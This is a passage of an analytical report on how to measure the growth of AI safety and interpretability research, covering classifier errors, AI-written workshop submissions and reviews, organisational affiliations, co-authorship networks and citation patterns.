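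Even without such checks, we can work out how bad the errors would have to be to produce the whole trend. Suppose the true share of safety papers did not change between 2023 and 2025. If precision was constant, recall would have had to rise fourfold, so in 2023 the model would have found at most a quarter of the safety papers, missing at least 300 while flagging 101. If recall was constant instead, no more than a quarter of the papers flagged in 2025 could have been correct. Either is possible, but would be a remarkably poor result for a model that reads the abstract.

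Smaller errors could still exaggerate the growth considerably. If recall rose from 60% to 80% and precision fell from 90% to 75%, the measured growth factor would be 1.6 times the true one. A measured fourfold rise would then correspond to a true rise of about 2.5-fold.

### More talk of safety in abstracts

Errors of this kind could arise if authors began to mention safety more often. The classifier receives only the title and abstract, so its labels depend on how authors present their work. Interpretability work that authors would have presented in 2021 as a way to understand what language models learn might be presented in 2025 as a way to make them safer. One additional sentence in the abstract could change the paper's class from explainable AI to safety.

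Abstracts at machine learning conferences do change in this way. According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), claims of novelty were about 2.2 times as frequent in 2024 as in 2015, and claims of scale about 3.0 times. At a steady rate, claims of novelty would grow 1.2-fold over two years and claims of scale 1.3-fold. If talk of safety had spread at the faster rate and the number of flagged papers had risen in proportion, correcting for this would reduce the fourfold growth in share to about threefold.

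This is only a guide to the possible size of the effect. Claims of novelty and scale are general boasts, while talk of safety may have spread much faster after 2023 because the subject became more prominent. But many of the added sentences would not change how a paper is classified. A competent classifier should not label a paper on faster training as safety research just because its last line mentions responsible deployment. The risk is greatest for interpretability, because the topic already qualifies under many definitions and the stated motive can decide the class.

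The tracker's data would allow a better test. If passing mentions caused much of the growth, papers with low scores on the seven-point rubric should have increased faster than those with high scores. Someone could also use the published code to rerun the classifier on a sample of abstracts with the sentences about safety deleted. If most interpretability papers then moved to another class, the count would reflect authors' motives more than their methods.

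### The conferences' own subject areas

Authors also classify their papers when they submit them, and these labels could be used to track growth over time without search terms or a language model. Hugging Face has a collection of accepted ICML papers with one dataset per year, and the 2026 records include a primary area for each paper, with 84 different values. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* counts the most frequent topics and keywords, including 1,053 appearances of "Large Language Models".

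The conferences do not seem to have published a tally of interpretability papers by area for 2024 to 2026, so there is no official trend to compare with the tracker's. Someone could compile a tally from records like those for ICML, but it could miss some interpretability papers, because each paper has only one primary area and an author who probes a language model may choose the area for language models instead. The areas can also change from year to year, as the tracks at the language conferences did.

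An area for interpretability would also include explainable AI with no connection to safety, which would help test the border between safety-relevant work and the rest. If the number of papers in the area grew much more slowly than the tracker's interpretability count, reclassification would explain part of the tracker's trend.

### Why keywords find fewer papers

Khanbayov and Kurban's keyword count found 140 mechanistic interpretability papers at five conferences from 2023 to 2025. The tracker found 1,215 safety papers at only three of those conferences over the same years. At the average share of 28%, about 340 of these would be on interpretability, well over twice the keyword count.

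This gap arises partly because the studies use different methods to identify papers and partly because they look for different kinds of research. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked a language model specifically about mechanistic interpretability in the proceedings they examined, which helps to separate the two effects.

| What is counted in the six proceedings | Papers |
|---|---|
| "Mechanistic interpretability" as a keyword label | about 70 (estimate) |
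| Mechanistic interpretability according to a language model | about 117 |
| The tracker's interpretability subdomain | about 190 (estimate) |
| All explainability research | 617 |

The first estimate assumes that all the keyword papers appeared at the three machine learning conferences, in proportion to each conference's size. If some appeared at ACL or CVPR, the estimate would be lower.

The first two rows cover the same subject, so the gap between them comes mostly from the method. The keyword count searched for a single label, whereas a language model can recognise the subject from a description. The model may also classify some papers as mechanistic that a specialist would not.

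The count of 190 is higher than 117 because the tracker's subdomain covers interpretability in general, so it can include a probing study or a concept-based method that isn't presented as reverse-engineering the network. It is still far below 617 because a paper must also count as safety research.

Despite these differences, the two counts grew by almost the same factor from 2023 to 2025, 7.7-fold for the keyword and 7.4-fold for the tracker's safety papers. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the keyword count doubled in 2024 and then grew 3.7-fold in 2025, while the safety count grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and then doubled. Perhaps interpretability research also jumped in 2024 and authors took another year to adopt the label. Or other kinds of safety research, such as alignment training and red-teaming, may have caused the 2024 jump, and interpretability followed. The tracker's classifications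 of individual papers, sorted by year and subdomain, would distinguish these explanations.

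## Submissions to the mechanistic interpretability workshop

Conference counts include only accepted papers, but the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has also published its submission counts. It received 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026, a 5.6-fold increase in two years.

In 2026 the workshop's programme chairs noticed that many papers seemed to be written by a language model. Although the chairs are specialists in the subject, they often read an abstract three times without understanding its claims. They therefore ran the submissions and reviews from all three editions through a detector for AI-written text.

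### Low barriers to submission

The workshop is easy to submit to. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invited work at any stage and described the event as non-archival, so authors can still publish the same paper elsewhere. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) accepted papers of four or nine pages, including those under review for NeurIPS. The number of submissions therefore rises quickly when interest in the field grows, but also when papers become easier to write.

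The three editions are not strictly comparable. Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) advertised an "expanded scope" for the second, and the gaps between editions were unequal. Nearly a year and a half passed between the first two workshops, so submissions grew a little less than twofold a year. Between the deadlines for the last two, in August 2025 and May 2026, submissions grew at a rate of about 3.7-fold a year.

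Attendance would be a useful check on interest, because language models can't inflate it the way they can inflate submission counts. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report more than 600 attendees at the NeurIPS 2025 edition, but one figure isn't enough to show a trend.

### How the detector scores a paper

The chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector, and closely followed a method from the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. As NeurIPS (2026) describes the method, Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability is above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags:

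score = 100 × flagged windows / all windows.

If 5 of a paper's 20 windows are flagged, the paper scores 25%. A flagged window can also contain human writing, so a paper that scores 100% may not be entirely model-written.

Pangram seems to rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. The NeurIPS chairs tested it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness in computing, held before ChatGPT's release, and none scored 50% or more. With a sample that size, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 2%, although audits cited by NeurIPS found rates below 0.1%. The chairs also had a language model edit ten short passages of human writing in various ways. Pangram did not flag the passages after proofreading or light copyediting, but it did flag text that the model had written from a one-sentence plan.

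The scores depend heavily on window size. With the default windows, 42.7% of the 2026 position papers scored at least 90%, but with windows of about 100 words only 12.7% did. Shorter windows make the detector less sensitive, which explains some of the drop. Of ten papers written by ChatGPT, all scored at least 90% with the default windows, but only seven did with the shorter ones. If all the high-scoring position papers had been like those ten, about 30% of the position papers would still have reached 90% with the shorter windows, so many of the high-scoring papers probably mixed human and machine writing.

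A more basic limitation is that Pangram measures writing style, which may not reflect how researchers did the work. A paper would score high if they spent six months on experiments and then asked a model to write them up, but low if they let an AI agent do the experiments and described the results in their own words.

### Which papers had high scores

The workshop chairs found that AI-generated writing became more common from one edition to the next. Solo-authored papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The share from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from about 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Both kinds of submission had higher AI-detector scores than average.

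Reviewers were much less likely to accept papers with high scores. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop selected for special attention, had less than a quarter of their text flagged. Scores were higher in each lower tier and highest among papers rejected after review or desk-rejected (turned down by the chairs before review).

The detector scores of the desk-rejected papers partly reflect how the chairs selected them. The chairs found candidates by running the detector on abstracts and checking bibliographies for invented references. One chair then read each flagged paper, and it was rejected only if the abstract was incomprehensible or the invented references were egregious. The chairs desk-rejected 59 of the 801 submissions, or 7%. A coherent paper with real references would have passed even if a model had written it, so this figure does not estimate how many submissions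 were written by models.

The pattern among reviewed papers is better evidence that papers with heavy AI writing tend to be weaker, although reviewers may also have marked papers down for their style. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that papers with more AI-generated text also tended to get lower review scores at ICLR 2026.

AI-generated text was less common in ICLR submissions. According to daily.dev's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, Pangram's developer found that 1% of 19,490 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025 were fully AI-generated and 9% were more than half AI-generated. The practice has spread quickly since. NeurIPS reports that in samples from its track for datasets and evaluations, the share of papers scoring at least 50% for AI-generated text rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026.

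### Reviews written by AI

Review can filter out weak papers only if reviewers read them carefully. Nearly all reviews for the 2024 workshop appeared human-written. In 2026, the AI-text detector Pangram flagged at least one passage in half the reviews and the whole text of 17%.

Papers that the detector confidently classed as AI-generated received a higher average recommendation from AI-generated reviews (3.82) than from human-written ones (3.08). The chairs then looked at 24 of these papers that had received both kinds of review, and the gap was larger, at 1.38 points. Because this compares scores for the same paper, the gap can't be explained by AI-generated reviews going to better papers. However, the sample is small, and reviewers who hand their work to a model may be more lenient anyway.

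Large conferences have the same problem. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025) reports that 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 398 reviewers broke ICML 2026's rules on language models, and that the conference responded by desk-rejecting 497 of their own papers, about 2% of all submissions. Those rejections are evidence about how people reviewed, and the rejected papers may have been entirely human-written.

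### Growth without the solo papers

If solo papers were the main source of the growth, leaving them out should make most of it disappear. There were about 13 of them in 2024 and 192 in 2026, so the remaining submissions grew by a factor of

(801 − 192) / (143 − 13) = 609 / 130 ≈ 4.7.

The overall factor was 5.6. Solo papers grew about fifteenfold, but they account for only 27% of the 658 additional submissions.

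Repeat submissions don't explain most of the growth either. In 2026, about 649 papers came from people who were first author only once. The other 152 came from people who were first author on two to six papers each, so there were between 25 and 76 of them. In total, there were roughly 670 to 730 different first authors, compared with about 135 to 138 in 2024, which is still about fivefold growth.

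Neither calculation corrects for machine-written work. Removing solo papers also removes those that people wrote entirely themselves, while many papers with several authors may be largely written by a model. AI tools may also have enabled some people to write their first paper, and these people would count as new first authors. A proper correction would require knowing how many submissions would not exist without the tools, which cannot be determined from writing style.

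The chairs attribute much of the growth to the expansion of AI research and point out that mechanistic interpretability is a young, fast-growing subfield. They also think AI tools probably played a significant part by making manuscripts easier to produce, but they do not try to separate these causes.

### Growth at the large conferences

For comparison, submissions to ICML's main track rose over the same two years. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* lists 9,653 submissions, close to the roughly 9,500 that the acceptance figures from ICML (2024) imply. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,107, and ICML (2026) reports 24,661.

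| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Growth, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability workshop | 143 | 320 | 801 | 5.6-fold |
| ICML main track | 9,653 | 12,107 | 24,661 | 2.6-fold |

ICML submissions grew 1.25-fold in the first year and doubled in the second. Interest in interpretability cannot explain a doubling of submissions to an entire conference, so some of the workshop's recent growth probably has causes that affect all of machine learning. Possible causes include papers becoming easier to write, the growing number of researchers, and the resubmission of papers that other conferences rejected.

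The workshop still grew more than twice as much as ICML. At ICML's growth rate, it would have received about 365 submissions in 2026 instead of 801. AI writing tools could explain the whole difference only if more than half of the 2026 submissions would not exist without them, even assuming the tools added nothing to ICML's total. That seems too many, given that the multi-author papers alone grew 4.7-fold, but the detector cannot rule it out.

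ICLR's organisers also attribute only part of the growth in machine learning papers to papers becoming easier to write. In presenting the conference's rules for 2027, they say that much of the growth came before AI tools could contribute much to research. They add that the tools can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot check the claims, and that competition for jobs pushes established researchers to use the tools to publish more.

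### How cheaper writing affects later counts

Researchers submit a paper when they expect the benefit, such as a line on a CV, to outweigh the work of finishing it. If writing takes less work, people will submit results they would previously not have written up, and may split one project into several papers. *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews* mentions possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of the same paper. Submissions can therefore rise without an equal rise in research effort. Some of the additional papers may still be useful, because AI agents can also run experiments and find errors in code.

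This makes a rise in paper counts from 2025 onwards weaker evidence of a rise in research than it was before. Preprint counts are the most vulnerable because preprints aren't peer reviewed before they are counted. An unknown part of the jump in the arXiv query's results from 2024 to 2025 may have come from papers becoming easier to write.

Peer review removes some of the excess submissions. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author qualified to serve as a reviewer, and the organisers link such papers to much of the recent rise in submissions across the field. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these papers and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. If it desk-rejected few other papers, they made up roughly 9% of accepted papers, less than half their share of submissions. The organisers said many of these papers were excellent, so their number doesn't measure how much submitted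 work was bad or machine-written.

But weak submissions can inflate the number of accepted papers even if reviewers reject every one of them, because conferences tend to accept a steady fraction of what they receive. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 serious papers and accepts 27%, or 2,700. If it receives 10,000 serious papers and 5,000 worthless ones the next year, and still accepts 27% of the total, it will accept 4,050 serious papers. ICML's acceptance rate was about 27% in both 2025 and 2026, while the number of papers it accepted doubled from 3,260 to 6,552. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes that year's acceptance rate, 24.5% of 21,575 submissions, as on par with earlier years.

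Shares are more reliable than counts here, because inflation that affects all topics equally doesn't change them. The rise the tracker shows in the safety share at ICLR and ICML from 2025 to 2026 is therefore better evidence of growing interest than the rise in the number of safety papers. The share could still mislead if machine-written papers are more common in interpretability than in other topics. They may be, since ICLR points to a post about "slopterpretability" by the chairs of COLM, a conference on language models.

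New limits on submissions will complicate later comparisons. For 2027, ICLR allows each author to submit at most 20 papers, only one of which can lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. TMLR, a machine learning journal where single-author papers increased 13-fold in one year, has introduced annual quotas. A drop in submissions after such changes may reflect the limits rather than less interest in the research.

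## Who writes the papers

Safety papers at the large conferences come from universities, company laboratories and specialised non-profits, which often work together. To count the papers from safety organisations, one has to decide what ties a paper to an organisation. The tie could be an author's employer or university, listed on the first page, or help from a funder or programme, named in the acknowledgements.

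### One author list, several answers

An invented paper has four authors. The first is a doctoral student at a state university, the second and fourth work there, and the third works at Google DeepMind. The student did the research on a fellowship at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. In the acknowledgements, they thank MATS for mentorship and Open Philanthropy (a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving) for a grant.

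| Rule | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|
| First author's affiliation | The university |
| Any author's affiliation | The university and Google DeepMind |
| Lead organisation | The university, or MATS if a fellowship counts as the host |
| Acknowledgements | MATS and Open Philanthropy |

By the first rule, no safety organisation had anything to do with this paper. By the last, two did.

The tracker's developers used several of these rules on the safety papers their classifier had found. They searched the first page and acknowledgements of about 2,300 papers for names on their own list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. They then used a language model to classify each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and to pick the organisation that led the work. About 600 papers, or 26%, had a confirmed link to a name on the list.

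MATS led the most papers (48), followed by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). The order changes if a paper counts for every organization with an author on it. Google DeepMind then has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

The ranking by lead organisation favours MATS and Mila. A company counts as the lead only if its own authors led the paper, while a fellowship counts as the host even if only the acknowledgements mention it. The developers were also deliberately lenient with non-corporate organisations, so Mila gets credit for some papers that its members only co-wrote or mentored.

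Among funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. An acknowledgement shows that a funder supported at least one author, but the paper might have been written without the money.

In ETO's data, which use a broader definition of safety, the largest producers are instead Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Tsinghua University is fifth, and the rest of the top ten are American institutions. Most papers from a university like Stanford would count as outside work in the tracker, unless a listed centre or funder appeared in them.

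### Growth outside the safety organisations

Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the developers could retrieve had such a link. The developers conclude that the safety organisations publish more every year, but that most of the field's growth comes from researchers outside them.

The fall from 56% to 16% is poor evidence on its own, because a single paper changes the 2019 share by 11 percentage points. The years 2020 to 2025 give a better comparison. If the total is 600, about 445 of the linked papers date from those years, or 34% of the 1,320 safety papers the conferences accepted. That would make the 2026 share about half the average for those six years.

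Missed links are unlikely to explain this drop. The developers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that raises the 2026 share only to about 17%. Another 45 papers had no retrievable text. If all of them had links, the uncorrected share would still be only 20%. The share would have stayed at 34% only if the search had missed more than half of the linked papers in 2026.

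Acknowledgements may be easier to miss than affiliations, because the search covered only the first part of them and authors leave them out of versions prepared for anonymous review. If the developers had these early versions for more papers from 2026 than from other years, they would have found fewer funders for that year.

The list of organisations is a bigger worry because new groups appear quickly, and a paper from a group that isn't on it counts as outside work. The linked share could therefore fall even if safety organisations were keeping pace with everyone else.

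The claim about growth is more reliable than the percentages. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of papers with available text rose by 945. Only 145 of the additional papers had a link, so about 85% of the growth came from papers without one. The small number of papers in 2019 hardly affects this result, because reclassifying all nine would change it by less than a percentage point.

But "outside" only means that the search found no listed name. It includes a student who chose the topic after reading Anthropic's articles, as well as a group that added a sentence about safety to work it was already doing. If a quarter of the 2026 papers came from outside groups like this, removing them from the count would raise the linked share to 21%, still well below 34%.

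### Counting the researchers

Staff numbers also suggest that safety organisations did not produce all of the growth in safety papers. Active technical safety organisations had about 620 full-time equivalents in a September 2025 count, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. Over those three years, the tracker's annual count of safety papers rose from 48 to 744. To account for all of that growth, each member of staff would have had to produce more than seven times as many conference papers. Some did start submitting work that they would once have posted on a blog, but an increase that large is hard to believe.

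The figure of 620 is a rough estimate, because its author found organisations with the help of an AI research tool and estimated staff from their websites. The table lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It also has only one staff figure for each organisation, so the fitted growth rate of 21% a year seems to reflect when organisations were founded more than how much each has expanded.

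The count covers people at safety organisations, which is a different group from people who do safety research. One academic in the field objected that many researchers work on safety full time without using the label, and the count's author agreed. The count also leaves out fellows. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, though far fewer will publish at a large conference.

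The table lists ten organisations under interpretability, with a total of 122 full-time equivalent staff. Six were founded in 2024, including the start-up Goodfire (29 staff) and the non-profit Transluce (15). The total is only a rough guide because each organisation has just one category. It includes all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff, although the company does plenty of other safety research, and none of Google DeepMind's 30, although that company has an interpretability team.

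Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates staff by research topic instead. It puts 100 to 200 full-time equivalents on reverse engineering networks and 50 to 100 on sparse coding, the approach behind sparse autoencoders. Nine smaller interpretability topics have ranges between 10 and 60. The estimates add up to several hundred people, but that total counts many of them more than once. Neel Nanda, for example, appears under at least four topics. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so even the individual ranges are rough.

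### Interpretability at the AI companies

The tracker's affiliation figures cover every kind of safety research. Its data include each paper's subdomain, so someone could extract the figures for the 657 interpretability papers.

IAPS counted interpretability papers separately for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It included a paper if the company's website linked to it or if the first author listed the company as an affiliation. Our invented paper would not qualify through its first author. IAPS found 80 safety papers from January 2022 to July 2024, of which 19 (24%) were on mechanistic interpretability. Only methods for learning from human feedback had more, with 31.

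Anthropic wrote most of the 19 interpretability papers. IAPS credits it with "12 out of the 17" but gives the total as 19 elsewhere. The 17 probably dates from before a correction to the search code, which raised the overall count from 61 papers to 80. If the correction added two interpretability papers, Anthropic wrote between 12 and 14 of the 19. IAPS suggests that Anthropic's larger output may reflect its own values and history more than any commercial incentive the three companies share.

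IAPS's count for Google DeepMind is too low. When Stein-Perlman (2024) summarised the results on LessWrong, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind replied that the count omitted about half of his company's mechanistic interpretability work. He named three papers, two blog posts of similar standard to Anthropic posts that IAPS had counted, and two more papers that would qualify under a broad definition. Including all seven would lower Anthropic's share from at least 63% to about half.

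Oscar Delaney of IAPS explained that the missing papers had no matching keyword in their titles and no link on the company's website. The Anthropic posts counted because Anthropic listed them as papers. He declined to add the missing papers by hand because that would have treated the companies differently. The comparison therefore depends partly on how each company runs its website.

Companies also publish some kinds of safety research more freely than others. IAPS points out that mechanistic interpretability is relatively safe to publish, while some work on robustness could help attackers. The 24% may therefore overstate interpretability's share of the companies' safety effort.

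With the seven additions, the three companies would have 26 items, less than a tenth as many as the roughly 300 to 350 interpretability preprints the arXiv query found over the same period. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, another commenter, took the low totals as strong evidence that most safety research comes from outside the leading companies. Ryan Greenblatt replied that counting papers was a bad way to settle this, although he thought outside research was competitive with the companies' own. A workshop-length experiment and a year of work by a large team each count as one paper, so the totals can show where most papers come from but not where most progress comes from.

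Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison, using wider categories, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them (12%) as safety or reliability research. They found that corporate work was increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Interpretability could serve both purposes, but a trend in those broad areas can't replace a count of interpretability papers.

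### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to study whether researchers from different communities work together, which affiliations don't show. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve venues between 2020 and 2025, including ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, ACL and EMNLP. They filtered these with a keyword search and then a language model, leaving 6,442 papers on safety or on ethics, here meaning subjects such as fairness, privacy and accountability.

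Each paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 means the paper had only safety keywords, and 0 means it had only ethics keywords. Each author was scored the same way across all their papers.

Of the 9,634 authors with a pure safety score, 8,401 had only one paper in the collection. Safety here is a broad category that includes explainability, but many people still contribute to it without publishing regularly at conferences.

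For the network itself, Roytburg and Miller kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together. They then measured homophily, the tendency to work with one's own kind:

homophily = ties within a camp / all ties.

Ties within a camp made up 83.1% of all ties, 73.5% of safety's ties and 68.2% of ethics' ties. The overall share is higher because a tie between the camps is included in both camps' totals but only once in the overall total. For every tie between the camps, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, which gives an overall share of (2.8 + 2.1) / (2.8 + 2.1 + 1) ≈ 83%.

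Roytburg and Miller describe the 83% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. The remaining 17% show that the labels can't be that strict. Two people who write a paper together both have it on their record, so one can't have worked only on safety and the other only on ethics. At least some authors with mixed records must therefore have been sorted into a camp, perhaps the one they lean towards. In the network, 51% of authors had mixed records, meaning keywords from both lists.

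To check that the result wasn't due to chance, Roytburg and Miller compared the network with two null models, which are randomised versions of it. One keeps all the ties but shuffles the authors' labels. The other keeps each author's number of ties but changes whom they connect to. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either null model.

Neither model allows for the way in which a shared paper shapes both authors' labels. Suppose that every author has three papers, that a coin flip makes each paper safety or ethics, and that authors belong to the camp with most of their papers. Two co-authors who share one paper each have a 75% chance of ending up in that paper's camp. They land in the same camp with probability

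0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%,

even though nobody chose a co-author by camp. Shuffling the labels would give about 50%. The real 83% is well above both, so researchers probably do prefer their own side, but part of the gap comes from the measure. A fairer test would shuffle the topics of the papers and then work out the authors' labels again.

The other results suggest a weaker divide than the word "schism" implies. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected, so at that distance ethics researchers are slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, compared with 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from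 the shape of the network rather than from any divide.

The study also groups researchers by topic rather than by whether they work at a safety organisation or in academia, so an Anthropic engineer and a Berkeley professor who both write about circuits belong to the same camp. The safety keywords include both "explainability" and "mechanistic interpretability", so a collaboration between those two communities would usually count as a tie within safety. High homophily is therefore compatible with close cooperation between safety organisations and mainstream interpretability researchers.

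The tracker has more direct evidence of such cooperation, though that evidence covers safety research as a whole. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 65 papers that the company did not lead and on 42 that it did.

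## How often other language-processing papers cite interpretability work

Researchers can use each other's results without co-writing papers, and citations record some of that use. Mosbach and colleagues measured how often papers on other language-processing subjects cite interpretability research. They looked at ACL and EMNLP papers from 2018 to 2023, so their data predate most of the field's recent growth.

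### Building the citation graph

They began with the 9,248 papers in the two conferences' proceedings, then used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, to add the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them. The resulting graph has 185,384 papers joined by 786,376 citations.

Submission tracks show which ACL and EMNLP papers since 2020 belong to "interpretability and analysis", but most papers in the graph come from elsewhere and have no track. Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict a paper's track from its title and abstract. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.61 over all tracks. In most of the errors they examined, the paper would also have suited the predicted track.

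They then tested the interpretability label on two more sets of papers. The classifier identified 82 of 105 interpretability papers that researchers had named in a survey (78.1%) and correctly classified 488 of 556 papers that two of the authors had labelled by hand (87.8%). On the hand-labelled set, it reportedly had perfect precision but only 42% recall.

The figures for the hand-labelled set can't all be correct. An accuracy of 87.8% means 68 errors. With perfect precision, every error is a missed interpretability paper, but the set reportedly contained only 50 interpretability papers. The recall could therefore be quite different from 42%, and the survey papers suggest it is much higher.

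### Citations from other tracks

According to the classifier, most citations to interpretability papers come from other tracks. Low recall inflates this share, because when the classifier misses an interpretability paper, its citations to other interpretability papers count as coming from outside the field. Mosbach and colleagues argue that low recall makes their positive results conservative, but that doesn't hold for this result. If 60% of citations came from interpretability papers and the classifier recognised 42% of those papers, only about 25% of citations would seem to come from within the field.

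They also repeated the count using only ACL and EMNLP papers with known tracks. Of 2,283 citations to interpretability papers, 846 (37%) came from the same track and 63% from other tracks. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on the classifier.

It is less impressive than it sounds, however, because other tracks contain far more papers. The two conferences published 6,994 papers with known tracks from 2020 to 2023, and 477 of them (6.8%) were in the interpretability track. Dividing the citations by the number of papers that could have made them gives

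within the track: 846 / 477 ≈ 1.8 citations per paper

other tracks: 1,437 / 6,517 ≈ 0.2 citations per paper.

Interpretability papers cited the interpretability track about eight times as often as other papers did. This is normal for a specialised subject. Mosbach and colleagues ranked the tracks by how much each cites itself, and interpretability was near the middle.

The outside citations also varied by track. Among references to papers with known tracks, 11.2% of those from the large language model track went to interpretability papers, compared with 1.3% of those from sentiment analysis (methods for detecting opinions in text). Both figures would have been about 6.8% if authors had spread their references evenly over all papers. However, the 11.2% represents only about 80 citations.

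### The Citation Success Index

Average citation counts are a poor way to compare tracks, because a handful of famous papers can supply most of the citations. Mosbach and colleagues instead used the Citation Success Index, the probability that a random paper from group A has more citations than a random paper from group B:

index = pairs in which A's paper has more citations / all pairs.

Suppose three interpretability papers have 3, 5 and 7 citations, and three translation papers have 1, 2 and 60. Pairing each interpretability paper with each translation paper gives nine pairs. Each interpretability paper has more citations than two of the three translation papers, so the index is 6/9, or 67%. But the average is higher for translation, at 21 citations compared with 5 for interpretability, because one translation paper has 60.

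In the real data, the interpretability track often scored above 50% against other tracks from the same year. In 2023, only the ethics and large language model tracks had an advantage over it. Its index against machine translation was 57.1%, a small lead, since the translation paper would have at least as many citations in about 43 of every 100 pairs.

The way the tracks were grouped may also partly explain the 2023 result. EMNLP had a track that year called "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models", and Mosbach and colleagues counted all of it as interpretability. Language modelling papers were attracting a lot of attention at the time and could have raised the index.

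### Papers that connect different subjects

A track could have many citations from just one neighbouring subject. To see whether interpretability papers connect different parts of the field, Mosbach and colleagues calculated each paper's betweenness centrality, which measures how often a paper lies on the shortest citation path between two others. For example, a study of how language models represent gender might link a paper on translation to a paper on bias when neither cites the other.

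The median interpretability paper had a centrality of 1.23 × 10⁻⁷. Only the large language model track had a higher median, at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷, and some tracks had a median of zero. Centrality had a correlation of only 0.33 with citation count, so it measures more than popularity.

These values are very small. If Mosbach and colleagues used the standard scaling and only the 6,994 papers with known tracks, the median interpretability paper was on the shortest routes between about six of the 49 million pairs of papers. The ranking compares tracks in which the typical paper connects few others.

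A high score also doesn't have to mean that a paper is influential, because the routes run through the papers it cites as well as the papers that cite it. An analysis paper that tests one model on translation, question answering and summarisation will probably cite work on all three. Those references make it a strong link between the three areas even if few researchers in them read it.

### Influence on other research

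A paper may cite a result that had no effect on it. Semantic Scholar labels citations by purpose and marks some as "highly influential". Other papers cited the leading interpretability papers mostly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. The most cited papers in the field as a whole were cited mostly for their methods, as expected, since many of them introduced popular models or datasets.

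Mosbach and colleagues then looked at the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability. Many cited interpretability work, but 28 had no interpretability reference that Semantic Scholar marked as highly influential. They concluded that the most influential work in language processing mentions interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them.

This is the main evidence against a large influence, but it is open to dispute. The other 22 papers did have such a reference, which is a substantial number for research that critics call useless in practice. The most cited papers also tend to be older, because they have had longer to collect citations. The list includes HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset from 2018, and BART, a language model from 2020. Their developers had less interpretability research to draw on than developers do today.

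Interpretability research also appears to have influenced less famous work. The two annotators read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers outside the track that had one of the ten most cited interpretability papers as a highly influential reference. More than a third proposed new methods. Some offered better ways to prompt a model with examples, and cited a study of which features of the examples matter. Others tried to reduce bias, and cited datasets used to test models for stereotypes.

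These cases show that interpretability can lead to improvements in models. But this isn't evidence that it is especially good at doing so, because 32% of the 50 most cited papers outside the track also proposed new methods. The stereotype datasets also show how broad the track is, since researchers can use them to measure a model's behaviour without learning anything about its internal computation.

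### What the influential interpretability papers were about

The annotators also labelled the themes of two groups of influential interpretability papers. The first was 29 papers that more than one survey respondent had named as an influence on their own work, and the second was the 50 most cited interpretability papers in the graph. A paper could have several themes.

| Named in the survey | Share | Most cited | Share |
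|---|---|---|---|
| Representation analysis | 34% | Analysis | 40% |
| New method | 24% | New method | 26% or 36% |
| Probing | 24% | Evaluation | 32% |
| Attention analysis | 21% | Explainability | 20% |
| Interventions | 17% | Linguistics | 16% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 17% | Probing | 16% |
| Attribution | 17% | | |

Mosbach and colleagues give two different figures for new methods among the most cited papers, 26% in the text and 36% in a table.

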